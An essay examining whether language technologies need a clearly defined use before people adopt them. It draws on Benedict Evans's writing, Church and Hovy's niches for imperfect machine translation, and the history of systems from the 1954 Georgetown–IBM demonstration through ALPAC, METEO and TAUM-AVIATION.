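# Are the Uses of Language Models Clear Enough for Adoption? The Question and Its History in Language Technology

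## The argument that language technology needs a clearly defined use

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds programs to handle human language, including programs that translate, recognize speech and answer questions. For most of the field's history, researchers built a separate system for each task, so a program that translated Russian could do nothing else. Today the field relies mainly on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. In training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. A vast number of repetitions, and some further training to follow instructions, produce a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, which will attempt almost any task a user can describe.

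How people should use such a program is less obvious. A use case is a specific task, done by specific users, for which one can say what a good result is and what harm a bad one would do. Drafting replies to customers whose parcels are late, for a clerk to check, is a use case, but "answering questions" is too general to be one. Researchers mostly compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred exam questions and an answer key. A parcel company may learn very little from a high exam score about how well a system would draft its replies. The evaluation gap is the difference between what a test measures and what matters when people use the system.

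The same output can be good or useless depending on the use case. In *Unbundling AI* (October 2023), the technology analyst Benedict Evans described asking ChatGPT for his own biography. It gave the right kind of university and the right kind of jobs, but not reliably the real ones. This would have been useless to anyone who wanted to know where Evans had studied, but it might have been perfect for a novelist inventing a character like him. Evans himself, if he needed a long biography, could have corrected the mistakes and still saved time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but users still need to know what the output is for to judge whether it is good enough.

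### The argument, step by step

The argument begins with demonstrations in which developers show a system doing something striking, often on inputs they picked themselves, as Georgetown University and IBM did with machine translation in 1954. The developers present the system as a general advance in handling language without naming a task.

Nobody can judge whether a language system works well enough without knowing what task it is for. A translation program that gets one word in twenty wrong is good enough for a chemist deciding whether a foreign paper deserves a proper translation, but not for a medicine label. Potential buyers with no specific task in mind judge a system by its demonstration and expect it to do everything else as well. Some buy it and are disappointed when they try it on ordinary text. Others never adopt it because they can't think what they would use it for.

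Disappointed buyers leave records, such as cancelled contracts and withdrawn funding, but people who never start using the technology leave almost none. Someone has to ask them why, and they may not know. Each step in the argument can also fail independently of the others. A developer can name a precise task and still oversell the product, and users can find a good task without anyone suggesting one.

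### Evans and the first spreadsheet

In *Looking for AI use-cases* (April 2024), Evans explained the problem using the example of VisiCalc, the first successful computer spreadsheet. Its inventor, Dan Bricklin, had watched a professor making a spreadsheet in chalk on a blackboard and realised that software could do the same. VisiCalc let accountants do a week's work in an afternoon, and they bought it as soon as they saw it, although an Apple II equipped to run it cost about $12,000 in 2024 money. A lawyer might have been just as impressed but would have had no reason to buy it. Lawyers needed word processors, which took longer to arrive. Evans compared himself to the lawyers. He had experimented with chatbots for eighteen months, and the one use that had taken off was writing code, which he doesn't do.

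Evans noted that the models made mistakes, so they were better suited to tasks where a plausible answer was enough than to tasks that needed a correct one. He thought the more fundamental problem was that "you have to think of the use-case", meaning that someone must notice a chore that takes up their time and see that a tool could do it. He did not regard this as the user's job. Bricklin had to have the idea, build the program and then go out and tell accountants why they wanted it. A language model might remove most of the building, but someone would still have to have the idea and explain it to users. Evans therefore expected companies to automate far more than before, but still one task at a time, with products that contain a language model much as older ones contain a database.

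Evans kept making this argument as models became much stronger over the following two years. In May 2025, in *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, he asked why so many people who knew how to use a chatbot opened one every week but not every day. He left open whether habits needed time to change or the chatbot was the wrong product. By February 2026 he leaned further towards the second explanation. ChatGPT then had some 800 to 900 million weekly users, but in *How will OpenAI compete?* Evans called their use "a mile wide but an inch deep". He doubted that a better model would help people who could think of nothing to ask the current one, so he did not think that model quality alone explained why people held back.

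In *AI eats the world*, a set of slides presented in May, Evans (2026) used the accountant and the lawyer as examples again, and gave coding as the clearest case of a product that fits its market. One slide also bears on how a use becomes clear. Evans says older software could automate anything that people could describe in logical steps, while the new kind can automate anything with enough training data and anything where "verification is scalable", meaning that people can check results in bulk.

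By then an obvious reply had appeared, that users need no Bricklin because a model will write any tool they request. Evans (2026) answered it in September in *AI, tools and transformation*. He wrote that a very good divorce lawyer thinks all day about cases and clients, not about what legal software might do. The hard part is therefore still knowing that one needs a tool and what it should do, even when code is easy to produce. This is why some firms send engineers into an office to spot tasks that the people working there no longer notice. Even then, a new way of paying suppliers may affect hundreds of people in several departments, and no single employee can decide on it for all of them.

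That last observation is probably right, and it complicates the argument because slow adoption does not by itself show that the use was unclear. An accounts department can know exactly what it wants and still wait eighteen months for the company to approve it. Evans's usage figures have a similar weakness, since how often people use a chatbot is at best a rough guide to whether they have found a use for it. Most people use tax software once a year and have no doubt about what it is for. The VisiCalc story is apt, but it is a single case that we remember because it succeeded.

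### Church and Hovy's good niches

Evans came to the question from the software market. Some thirty years earlier, Kenneth Church of AT&T Bell Laboratories and Eduard Hovy of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute had come to it from the problem of testing. They had recently begun work on machine translation and started by reading what others had written about evaluating it. *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* (Church and Hovy, 1993) was the result, and it first circulated as a report dated July 1991.

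They found many measures, but none that made sense for every application. Some developers counted the words in their dictionaries and the rules in their grammars. These counts are easy to collect and help track one system as it grows, but they may have nothing to do with usefulness. Others graded translated sentences one at a time, tested how well readers understood whole texts, or counted the keystrokes needed to repair the output. Financial measures, such as cost per acceptable page, came closest to what a buyer cares about and often made the systems look bad.

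A general "success rate" could also mislead. One published review put METEO, a system for translating weather forecasts, at 80 percent and Metal, a system that took on unrestricted text, at 45 to 85 percent. METEO's figure was the share of its input that it handled without a professional translator's help, while Metal's was the share of its translations that evaluators considered correct. A reader who compared the figures directly might have concluded that the systems worked about equally well, when METEO had come close to solving the small problem of translating forecasts and Metal was still some way from solving the large one of translating any text.

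Church and Hovy concluded that developers should choose the application first. A good choice often makes it fairly clear how to test the system, and the system is likely to do well on the test. Without an identified application, a satisfying test is very hard to find. In the abstract of the journal version, they suggested that looking for a more appropriate application might raise a system's performance more than improving the system would.

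They called a suitable application a niche: a limited use in which an imperfect system is still worth having. One of their own proposals was "Cliff-note mode", an email reader that would print English equivalents beneath the main words of a French message. It supplies most of the examples for their six criteria:

1. The application should set reasonable expectations. Nobody who buys a word-by-word glossary expects a polished translation.
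2. It should make sense economically. Looking words up in a table costs very little, whereas a draft that takes longer to repair than to write afresh loses money.
3. It should attract the intended users. A recipient with weak French may be glad of the glosses, and one who dislikes them can switch them off.
4. It should exploit the machine's strengths and not compete with the human's. The program supplies vocabulary, and the reader supplies grammar and knowledge of the subject.
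5. Users should be able to see what the system can and cannot do. Church and Hovy's program would have glossed *nom* ("name") as "behalf", because it had learned from parliamentary debates full of the phrase *au nom de*; a reader who knows that it treats words singly will not trust it with phrases.
6. It should move the field towards a sensible long-term goal. A tool that glosses words today can gloss phrases later, and perhaps one day whole sentences.

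Any product must meet the second and third of these conditions. The first and fifth are closer to the argument about clear uses, since both concern what users believe about the system. The fifth may also have become harder to satisfy as systems improved, because the limits of a word-by-word glossary are obvious, while a language model writes fluently even when it is wrong. Evans remarked in 2023 that perfect prose tends to hide weak content.

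Church and Hovy knew their advice had a weakness, because a developer who picks an easy task will get a flattering result. "There is a fine line between realism and fraud," they wrote, and they drew it between applications that have real value and those that only look as if they would grow into something valuable. The problem is worse for a historian, because narrow tasks tend to be both clear and easy, and it is hard to know which of the two explains a system's success. The six criteria are also Church and Hovy's considered judgement, based on reading about other people's trials, and they did not test them on a new set of systems.

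### Technologies whose uses came later

Many economists would say that this argument gets the order wrong, because some technologies spread before people discover most of their uses. The podcast summary *AI Eats the World* (Evans and Torenberg, 2025) itself raises this possibility when it asks whether AI is one more shift of computing platform or "something closer to electricity".

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory in a 1995 article, *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?*. A general-purpose technology finds uses across much of the economy, keeps improving, and makes other people's inventions more worthwhile. Better computer chips give someone a reason to design a hearing aid around them, and demand from hearing-aid makers gives chip makers a reason to improve the chip. The chip maker does not need to know anything about hearing. Requiring it to list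 the uses in advance would be unreasonable, and the list would leave out the most valuable ones, because they depend on things nobody has invented yet.

The economic historian Paul David gave the classic example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). When American factories first adopted electric power, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. They gained little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This change took some four decades from the first power stations, because it required new buildings and people who knew how to plan them. A buyer in the 1880s who insisted on a full statement of electricity's uses would have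 waited a long time without learning anything about how to use it.

On this view, early use of a new technology should be expected to be shallow, because people have to experiment, and the experiments change the work. Recent data from OpenAI give this view some support. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, which the company had designed for software development. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and it grew fastest among people who were not software developers. About a quarter of users had taken up "skills", shareable instructions for complex workflows, so some were evidently reorganising their work around the tool. The study comes from OpenAI's own staff and paid contractors, and rapid growth in use does not show how much the work was worth. Still, the findings are some evidence against the claim that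 a supplier must name each use before people will adopt it.

Evans has made the same reply himself. In January 2019, in a remark the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Evans said that phone companies did not need to decide the uses of 5G mobile networks in advance, any more than Intel had to decide what faster processors were for. In 2025 he recalled that when he was a young telecoms analyst, everyone asked what the "killer app" would be for 3G, an earlier mobile standard. He now thinks that was the wrong question, because people wanted the internet in their pocket.

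These remarks are compatible with the spreadsheet story, in which Bricklin had to know one use even though Intel did not have to know what the uses would be. Electric motors also had a clear first use, which was to turn the shaft that the steam engine had turned, and the unforeseen uses came later. This leaves a narrower dispute about who has to name the use, and whether they must do it before the technology spreads or can do it as it spreads.

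### The hype cycle

Many people in business would describe the same events with the "hype cycle", a curve of expectations over time that the research and advisory firm Gartner has published since 1995. A breakthrough or demonstration triggers interest, and expectations climb higher than the technology can justify. They then fall into what Gartner calls the trough of disillusionment. As people work out what the technology is good for, expectations rise more slowly, then level off as it comes into steady use.

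The first half of the curve matches the argument about clear uses quite closely. The second half shows a recovery, for which the evidence is poor. Michael Mullany, a venture investor, reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016 and found that few technologies moved along the curve in order. Many appeared on one year's chart and then vanished. *The Economist* similarly found in 2024 that only a minority of the technologies it traced went from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that most of those that fell into the trough stayed there. Other technologies became common without a crash.

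People find the curve persuasive partly because they remember the technologies that survived, such as the web after the dot-com crash. The curve also doesn't explain what causes the pattern. Someone who knows only that a technology is in the trough cannot tell whether it will recover, whereas the argument about clear uses at least implies that it will recover if somebody finds a task for it and won't otherwise.

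### What would count for and against the argument

The strongest support for the argument would be a system that failed when its makers sold it for every purpose, then succeeded with little technical change once someone gave it a specific job. It would also help if, of two equally capable systems from the same period, only the one with a defined task lasted. Evidence from people who never adopted a system would support the argument if they gave the lack of a clear use as their reason, rather than price, legal risk or the difficulty of connecting the system to their records.

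A system that spread widely and stayed in heavy use before anyone had named its tasks would count against the argument. So would failures that poor quality alone explains, since a program that misheard every third word would fail however well its makers had defined its task. If people abandoned a system with a clear task and good test results, that would show that a clear use is not enough. The careful form of the argument would survive this, but it would be less helpful to anyone deciding what to build or buy.

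Both sides can explain away evidence against them. Defenders of the argument can claim after any success that its use was clear, so their argument should be tested against what developers and buyers wrote down beforehand. Those who favour the general-purpose view can answer every failure by saying that the uses have not arrived yet. Electricity did take about forty years to transform the factory, but machine translation has already had more than seventy.

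## Machine translation from the 1954 demonstration to the 1966 ALPAC report

On 7 January 1954, reporters at IBM's headquarters in New York watched a computer translate Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched a sentence onto cards in Roman letters, and within seconds a printer produced the translation. Several major newspapers carried the story on their front pages the next day, at a time when most readers had never heard of a computer doing anything except arithmetic.

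IBM and Georgetown University had built the system together. Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown's language institute, had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. The linguist Paul Garvin worked out the rules and the dictionary, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them on an IBM 701, a computer that took up about as much floor space as a tennis court.

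*The first public demonstration of machine translation*, by the historian John Hutchins, reconstructs how the system worked, using press reports and the participants' later accounts. The system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, some whole words and others only stems or endings. The dictionary covered only the words needed for the chosen sentences, which numbered just over sixty. Most described chemical processes and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". The others dealt with subjects such as politics, law and military affairs. The team avoided most of what makes Russian hard to translate. The sentences contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and very few needed "the" or "a", which Russian lacks and a translator has to supply.

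### One sentence, step by step

Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The first code determined which rule the program applied when it reached that entry. The other two were cues the program could look for when processing a neighbouring entry. Five of the six rules used these cues to choose the English word, the word order, or both, and the sixth copied out the English.

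The reporters' favourite sentence was *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*. The printer gave "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." The program worked through it as follows:

1. *Vyelyichyina* had one equivalent, "magnitude", which the program copied.
2. The dictionary held *ugla* in two pieces. The stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle". Its first code, 121, made the program check the next entry for the number 221 or 222. The ending *-a* carried 222, so the program took the second equivalent, "angle".
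3. The ending *-a* could itself become "of" or nothing. Its code, 131, made the program look for a 23 in the entry before. Finding none, it chose "of" and put it in front of the noun.
4. *Opryedyelyayetsya* had one equivalent, "is determined".
5. *Otnoshyenyi-* could be "relation" or "the relation". The program looked ahead for a 25, found it on the ending of *dlyini*, and chose "the relation". The ending *-yem* gave "by", which moved to the front.
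6. *Dlyini* and *dugi* became "of length" and "of arc" in the same way as *ugla* became "of angle".
7. *K* could be "to" or "for", and a 221 on the stem *radyius-* selected "to". The ending *-u* could also mean "to", but the program found a 23 on *k* and printed nothing, which avoided "to to radius".

The program had no information about nouns, verbs or subjects. It translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes" depending on a code attached to the word before it. The name Vladimir had the code for "appears" because in one of the sentences Vladimir appears for work late. In another sentence, about the science of oxygen compounds, the subject is "science", but the program used the code for "compounds", the word next to the verb. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery".

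Members of the Georgetown group later denied that the demonstration was a deception, since a real program had produced the sentences by following its rules. Hutchins accepts this for the chemistry sentences, because new words could have gone into the same patterns. But the general sentences depended on codes Garvin had devised for the demonstration.

### What the press and the organisers predicted

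Robert Plumb's *New York Times* article *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (1954) reported no foreseeable limit to the number of words or languages the machine could handle. The researchers believed that within a few years it might make translation "quick, accurate and easy", particularly in technical subjects. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM said IBM would design a special translating machine, which should be ready in three to five years. Georgetown expected to finish the linguistic work in the same time.

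Dostert was more cautious in places. He called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and said nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get out an English one. But he predicted that in five years, perhaps three, machines might be translating important subject areas in several languages. He guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

The reports gave the size of the experiment, 250 words and six rules, but readers could not tell how closely Garvin had fitted the rules to the sentences. The organisers also had a use in mind, since American officials badly wanted to know what Soviet scientists were publishing, so the case fits the argument about clear uses only loosely. The task was fairly definite, but the demonstration covered seven subjects, which suggested a general ability that the program did not have.

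The demonstration succeeded in raising money. According to Hutchins, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), working through the National Science Foundation, paid Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million more. The university hired more than twenty researchers. They studied the 1954 codes for a few months, decided not to build on them, and started again with other methods.

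### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a founder of the field, made the best-known objection. He had taken up the first research post in machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1951, and had organised the conference that won Dostert over. In a 1960 survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, he argued that researchers were wrong to pursue fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning output as good as a competent translator's with no human help. He thought this was impossible, not just a long way off.

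His example was a story about a boy named John, who looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and a translator has to choose between them because many languages have a different word for each. The story doesn't mention size, but English readers choose the enclosure without noticing, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.

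Bar-Hillel did not think that letting the program examine more of the surrounding text would help, because the meaning depends on a fact about the world that the text does not contain. He also did not think that developers could supply such facts. The machine would need something like a universal encyclopedia and the ability to reason from it, which he dismissed as a fantasy. He was wrong in the long run, since today's language models learn many such facts from text and handle the sentence easily, but no program that a government agency could have bought in 1960 came close to doing this.

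The argument shows that such a program will sometimes choose the wrong word, but not how often this would happen in a chemistry paper or whether a chemist would be misled. Bar-Hillel recognised that imperfect translation could still be useful. He said that developers had to give up either full automation, by having a person work with the machine, or high quality, by accepting rougher output for readers who could make do with it.

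### What ALPAC examined

By 1964 the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been funding machine translation research for about a decade. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee published its report, *Language and Machines*, in 1966.

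The committee observed that most of the money had been meant to bring practical benefits, so it looked at translation as a whole, including human translation, to see whether anyone needed a machine to do it. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used freelance translators, had 4,000 under contract and employed only about 300 in an average month. No intelligence organisation was asking for more money for human translation, and some said they already lacked the analysts to read more translations.

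ALPAC even suspected that the government was translating too much. Referees for American journals judged only 31 percent of the articles in two issues of a Soviet physiology journal worth publishing. The committee estimated that the government spent about $13 million a year on translation. Over the previous ten years, the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and closely related work. So machine translation had a clear but small use, at least for the American government. The finding applies less well to other countries, because English was already the main language of science and American scientists needed less translation than most.

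The committee then examined cost and speed. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division already ran a translation service in which people corrected the machine's output before anyone used it, which is called post-editing. Post-edited translation cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for in-house human translation and $33 for outside contractors. The freelance service cost only $16 per 1,000 English words. An English translation usually has more words than the Russian original, so the real difference in cost was somewhat smaller. Expert reviewers also preferred the freelancers' text.

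The Air Force service was also slow. An average document took 109 days and an urgent one 44, while the freelance service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Most of the Air Force's delay came from post-editing, production and the queues between stages, which a faster translation program would not have shortened.

Evidence on post-editing was mixed. In ALPAC's own trial, post-editing took as long as translating from scratch. It tended to help slow translators and hold back fast ones, and most translators found it tedious. But the Air Force's figures suggested that its staff post-edited faster than they translated.

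The committee also asked how well people could read machine translations. In a 1965 study at the American Institutes for Research, D. B. Orr and V. H. Small tested readers on the same Russian documents in three versions: a human translation, post-edited machine output, and raw (uncorrected) machine output. The table gives the results relative to the human translation.

| Subject | Version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
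|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Raw | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics | Post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences | Raw | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences | Post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Post-editing cost about as much as human translation. It recovered more than half of the lost comprehension in physics, but almost none in the earth sciences. Raw output did worse on every measure, and ALPAC called it slow and painful to read, though people still understood a good deal of it. Whether losing about a quarter of comprehension matters depends on whether the reader wants to repeat an experiment or just find out what a paper is about.

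### The 1954 sentences as a yardstick

The committee printed passages from four systems of the time, all translating the same Russian article on space biology, to show what raw output looked like. One turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". Another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The third gave several alternatives for many words and left the reader to choose, and the fourth left much of the Russian untranslated. The committee then listed eleven sentences from the Georgetown–IBM system, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and pointed out that these older samples were more readable.

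Michael Zarechnak, who had helped to design Georgetown's later system, argued that this was unfair in his contribution to Henisz-Dostert, Macdonald and Zarechnak's *Machine translation* (1979). In a passage that Church and Hovy quote, he points out that one should expect errors of every kind when a computer translates 100,000 words that nobody has examined beforehand. The 1954 text was short and had been examined in advance. Hutchins agrees, and criticises the committee for comparing working systems with a showcase demonstration.

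Zarechnak was right that the comparison cannot show that the technology had worsened. But the committee knew the early sentences were special. It described them as "simple, or selected, text" and added in a footnote that success with such material had no practical significance. It also called the early translations "deceptively encouraging", which is close to Zarechnak's own point. Its conclusions did not depend on the comparison, since the costs and the lack of demand would have been the same without a demonstration.

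Church and Hovy think the demonstration did more harm than good because later systems had to live up to it. They suggest that with more modest expectations, people might now remember the work of the 1960s much more favourably. That seems plausible for the field's reputation, but more modest expectations seem less likely to have improved the Air Force's accounts.

### The recommendations and the loss of funding

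ALPAC found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended spending instead on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and on making human translation faster, cheaper and better. It said sponsors should support computational linguistics as a science, without expecting it to improve translation soon. Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for this research.

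The second recommendation allowed for machines in a smaller role. At the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, translators underlined the technical terms they wanted help with, and a computer printed a glossary for that document. In trials with four translators, those using ordinary dictionaries took 66 percent longer on average than those using the glossary, who also made a third fewer errors. The trials were very small, but a computer of 1965 could reliably look up terms, a task that had been taking up much of the translators' time.

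Some members of the Academy feared that the report, read on its own, would lead agencies to cut off computational linguistics as well, so Pierce wrote a separate statement defending that field, but not machine translation. Hutchins (1996) says in *ALPAC* that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, and that for years afterwards an interest in the subject was almost shameful. In *Machine Translation over Fifty Years*, Hutchins gives a shorter period, saying that research in the United States virtually stopped for more than a decade.

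### The readers at Ispra and Oak Ridge

Meanwhile, scientists at two nuclear research centres were using unedited translations from Georgetown's system, essentially the same one that had produced the mistranslation "maritime piglets". The Euratom centre at Ispra in Italy had installed the system in 1963, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee received a copy in 1964.

*Computerized Russian Translation at ORNL*, by Jordan, Brown and Hutton (1977), who worked on the Oak Ridge version, describes how the service operated. Scientists asked for the papers they wanted, typists keyed in the Russian, and the computer usually printed the English next to the original. Readers who knew the subject received the translation uncorrected. They paid the running costs, mostly for typing, but not the development costs. François Kertesz, who kept the service going through years of uncertain funding,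 wrote in 1964 that awkward wording might be worth accepting to get a paper at once instead of days or weeks later, and that only the person who needed the information could decide. By 1971 Bar-Hillel was also calling the user "the first and final judge" of how much quality to trade for speed.

ALPAC had also found a need for faster translation. It quoted a defence research organisation that wanted fewer routine translations and a quicker response to special requests, and a survey in which scientists complained about delays. But the committee wanted to speed up human translation, while Oak Ridge offered a worse translation immediately. Only some readers would accept that, mostly specialists who could work out what a garbled sentence meant.

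In 1972 and 1973 Bozena Henisz-Dostert surveyed the users at both centres. Church and Hovy report that 96 percent had recommended the service to colleagues or would do so, and that 87 percent preferred a machine translation to a human one that took three times as long to produce. Yet the users judged 21 percent of the text unintelligible and said that it took almost twice as long to read as an English original. Some liked being able to throw a translation away without guilt if the paper proved dull, because nobody had laboured over it. They had even grown fond of certain mistakes, and asked the developers not to correct "waterfalls", which the system printed instead of "cascades".

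Lynne Bowker, who studies translation technology, noted that the large literature on evaluating machine translation contains little about the people who receive it, and named this survey as one of the few detailed exceptions. The survey is still weak evidence of how readers in general would react, because all 58 respondents, according to Jordan and colleagues, were users of the service. Anyone who had given up after one translation, or had decided against the service after seeing a colleague's copy, would probably not have been asked. Some questions must also have had a different number of respondents, because the 92.4 percent who rated the quality "good" or "acceptable" would be 53.6 of 58 people.

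The question about waiting three times as long also included a delay that favoured the machine, so the answers do not show what users would have chosen if a human translation had been available just as quickly. The survey was not fully independent either, since its results appeared in the same book as Zarechnak's defence of the Georgetown work. More seriously, readers can report the sentences they failed to understand, but not those they misunderstood. Orr and Small's test, in which readers of raw output were 10 to 16 percent less accurate, suggests that readers misunderstood sentences fairly often.

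The users' behavior is more convincing than their survey answers. They could have ignored the service, but they kept ordering and paying for translations, eventually many thousands of pages. One user admitted to answering the questionnaire more harshly than he spoke in conversation, because he feared the developers would stop improving the system if he seemed satisfied. In 1977, eleven years after ALPAC's report, Jordan and colleagues were still adding to the dictionary at the users' suggestion.

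## Translation systems at work since 1977: weather bulletins, aircraft manuals and post-editing

Canada began funding machine translation while American sponsors were giving up on it. The Canadian government works in both English and French, so it constantly needs translation. From 1965 it funded a research group at the Université de Montréal, later known as TAUM. By 1973 the group had an experimental system that could handle most kinds of English sentence, according to *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* (Kittredge, 1981). But the system needed so many rules that no computer could hold them all in memory, and its grammars were still incomplete. TAUM decided to start with a kind of text that needed fewer rules.

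According to Thouin (1982), in *The METEO System*, a translator in the government's weather translation office suggested forecasts, pointing out how repetitive and limited they were. The office badly wanted help because translators had only 30 minutes to return each bulletin, made mistakes out of boredom, and rarely stayed longer than six months. TAUM won a contract in 1975, and its system, METEO, went into service on 25 May 1977. This is almost the reverse of the VisiCalc story, since the person with the chore approached the programmers.

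### How METEO translated a forecast

A typical bulletin contained sentences such as "Rain occasionally mixed with sleet today changing to snow this evening." The sentences had no tensed verb, and nearly all belonged to one of five types, such as wind speeds or high and low temperatures. A later collection of weather reports, with more than four million pairs of English and French sentences, had a vocabulary of only about 10,000 words. Weather forecasting is therefore a restricted domain, a subject with few enough words and sentence patterns for a system to cover almost completely.

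Take the sentence "Fog along the coast this evening." METEO dealt with it in five steps:

1. It recognised the bulletin by a code at the top and separated the headings and place names from the forecast itself.
2. It looked up every word. The dictionary labelled "fog" as an atmospheric condition, and had other labels for such things as geographic features and periods of time.
3. It grouped the words into as many as four parts: a condition, a change in the condition, a place and a time. Only the condition was compulsory. This sentence has a condition, a place and a time.
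4. It joined the parts into a tree, a diagram of how they fit together, with French words in place of the English ones.
5. It put the French words in order and adjusted their endings.

If a word was missing from METEO's dictionary, or the sentence fit none of its patterns, the system sent the whole English sentence to a translator's screen and later inserted the translator's French into the bulletin. It never offered a partial translation or a choice of several translations.

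Most of the sentences the system rejected had faulty punctuation or formatting, and many others contained an unknown word, often a misspelling. Unusual grammar was the rarest cause, but it could affect the most urgent sentences, because forecasters wrote full sentences when the weather was dangerous. Kittredge quotes a warning from Winnipeg that people in the area "should be on the lookout for these severe weather conditions". Such sentences made up less than 1 percent of a typical text, so TAUM left them to human translators.

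When Thouin described the system, the office had 18,000 words a day to translate and submitted about 11,000 of them to METEO. METEO handled 80 percent of those without help, or about half of the office's work. The 80 percent rate later rose to 97 percent, on 20 million words a year, but Church and Hovy report that this was largely because of better communications, since noise on the lines had been garbling the English before METEO received it.

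These percentages measure how much METEO accepted, not how much it translated correctly. Translators only spot-checked the accepted sentences, and Thouin thought it unwise that they could not routinely reread and correct them. Still, the government extended the service across Canada without hiring more translators, and by then almost everyone in the office had stayed at least two or three years. Versions of METEO remained in use until 2001, when a competitor's system replaced it after an open tender.

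The success was hard to repeat, even with other weather forecasts. The company that maintained METEO built a new version for the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta. Chandioux and Grimaila (1996), in *"Specialized" Machine Translation*, explain that American forecasts differed too much in style to reuse the Canadian rules. One forecaster began writing "tommorrow", and "Georgia Horse Park" was shortened over a few days to "GHP". The company updated the rules nine times and reported 93.2 percent success on 306,000 words, with bilingual meteorologists checking the output. The company itself said this custom approach does not suit most translation work. Church and Hovy also doubted that developers would find many other domains that were as limited as weather and that people cared about.

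### What METAL's percentages measured

METAL, which the University of Texas developed with money from Siemens, translated German telecommunications and data-processing texts into English. Church and Hovy warned against comparing its 45 to 85 percent "correct" with METEO's 80 percent. *The LRC Machine Translation System* (Bennett and Slocum, 1985) defines METAL's figure as the share of sentences that professional editors left unchanged or changed only in style when they revised the output.

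The result depended on the text and on whether the team had seen it before. In a "blind" test, the linguists who wrote the grammar had not seen the text, although their colleagues had received a list of its words and added any missing ones to the dictionary. In a "follow-up" test, METAL translated the same text again after the team had studied the mistakes in the first translation. The result was 75 percent in one blind test on about ten pages.

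METAL would have scored zero on METEO's measure, because a person had to check everything it produced. METEO's score on METAL's measure is unknown, since no editor went through all the sentences METEO accepted. METEO's translators knew which fifth of the text needed their attention. METAL's editors could never skip a sentence, but they always had a draft to work from, because METAL translated phrase by phrase when it could not analyse a whole sentence. Bennett and Slocum themselves called correctness figures "virtually meaningless" and thought a system should be judged by whether editors would accept its output and whether the whole job cost less.

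### TAUM-AVIATION and the cost of revision

In 1976, before METEO was in service, TAUM began work on aircraft maintenance manuals. The need was at least as clear as it was for weather bulletins. Kittredge mentions an aeroplane with 90 million words of English documentation, and the four qualified translators would have needed well over ten years to translate it into French.

But the language was much harder. In "Remove dust cap and drain plug", the word "drain" could be a verb, and a program can rule that out only if it knows that plugs can't be drained. French has several words for "valve", depending on the kind. If one sentence mentioned a "bypass valve" and the next called it "this valve", TAUM-AVIATION could not connect the two, because it translated each sentence separately. Like METEO, it usually produced nothing when its analysis failed. Isabelle and Bourbeau (1985), in *TAUM-AVIATION*,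 report that this happened with 20 to 40 percent of sentences.

In 1980 an independent consultant compared the system with human translation on 14,000 words of manuals for hydraulic equipment, according to Macklovitch (1984). The table gives the direct costs in Canadian dollars per word.

| Task | Machine translation | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and input | 0.014 | none |
| Translation | 0.079 | 0.100 |
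| Human revision | 0.068 | 0.030 |
| Transcription and proofreading | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Total | 0.183 | 0.145 |

Using the machine saved 2.1 cents a word on translation but added 5.9 cents a word in the other steps, so the finished text cost about 26 percent more than human translation. Most of the added cost was in revision, and Macklovitch attributes much of that to sentences the machine had not translated at all, since the revisers generally liked the ones it had translated.

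The main difference between METEO, which succeeded, and TAUM-AVIATION, which failed, was that METEO's accepted sentences went out unrevised, whereas a person had to revise all of TAUM-AVIATION's. The revisers were also paid much more than the translators whose work they normally checked. Both systems rejected about a fifth of their text, so the rejection rate does not explain the different outcomes.

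If computing had cost half as much, the machine's total in the table would have been 14.35 cents, slightly less than the human one, and computing did become far cheaper. The consultant also noted that the system halved the human time needed, which matters if only four people can do the job. But these figures covered only direct costs. To recover its development costs, the system had to translate at least six million words a year, far more than hydraulics could supply, and each new subject needed new dictionary entries. When TAUM tried the system on electronics, the grammar worked as well as before, but the rules about which words could go together did more harm than good.

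The government stopped funding TAUM-AVIATION and the group broke up. The project had a definite task, definite users and a careful test, and it still failed, so a clear use was not enough for adoption.

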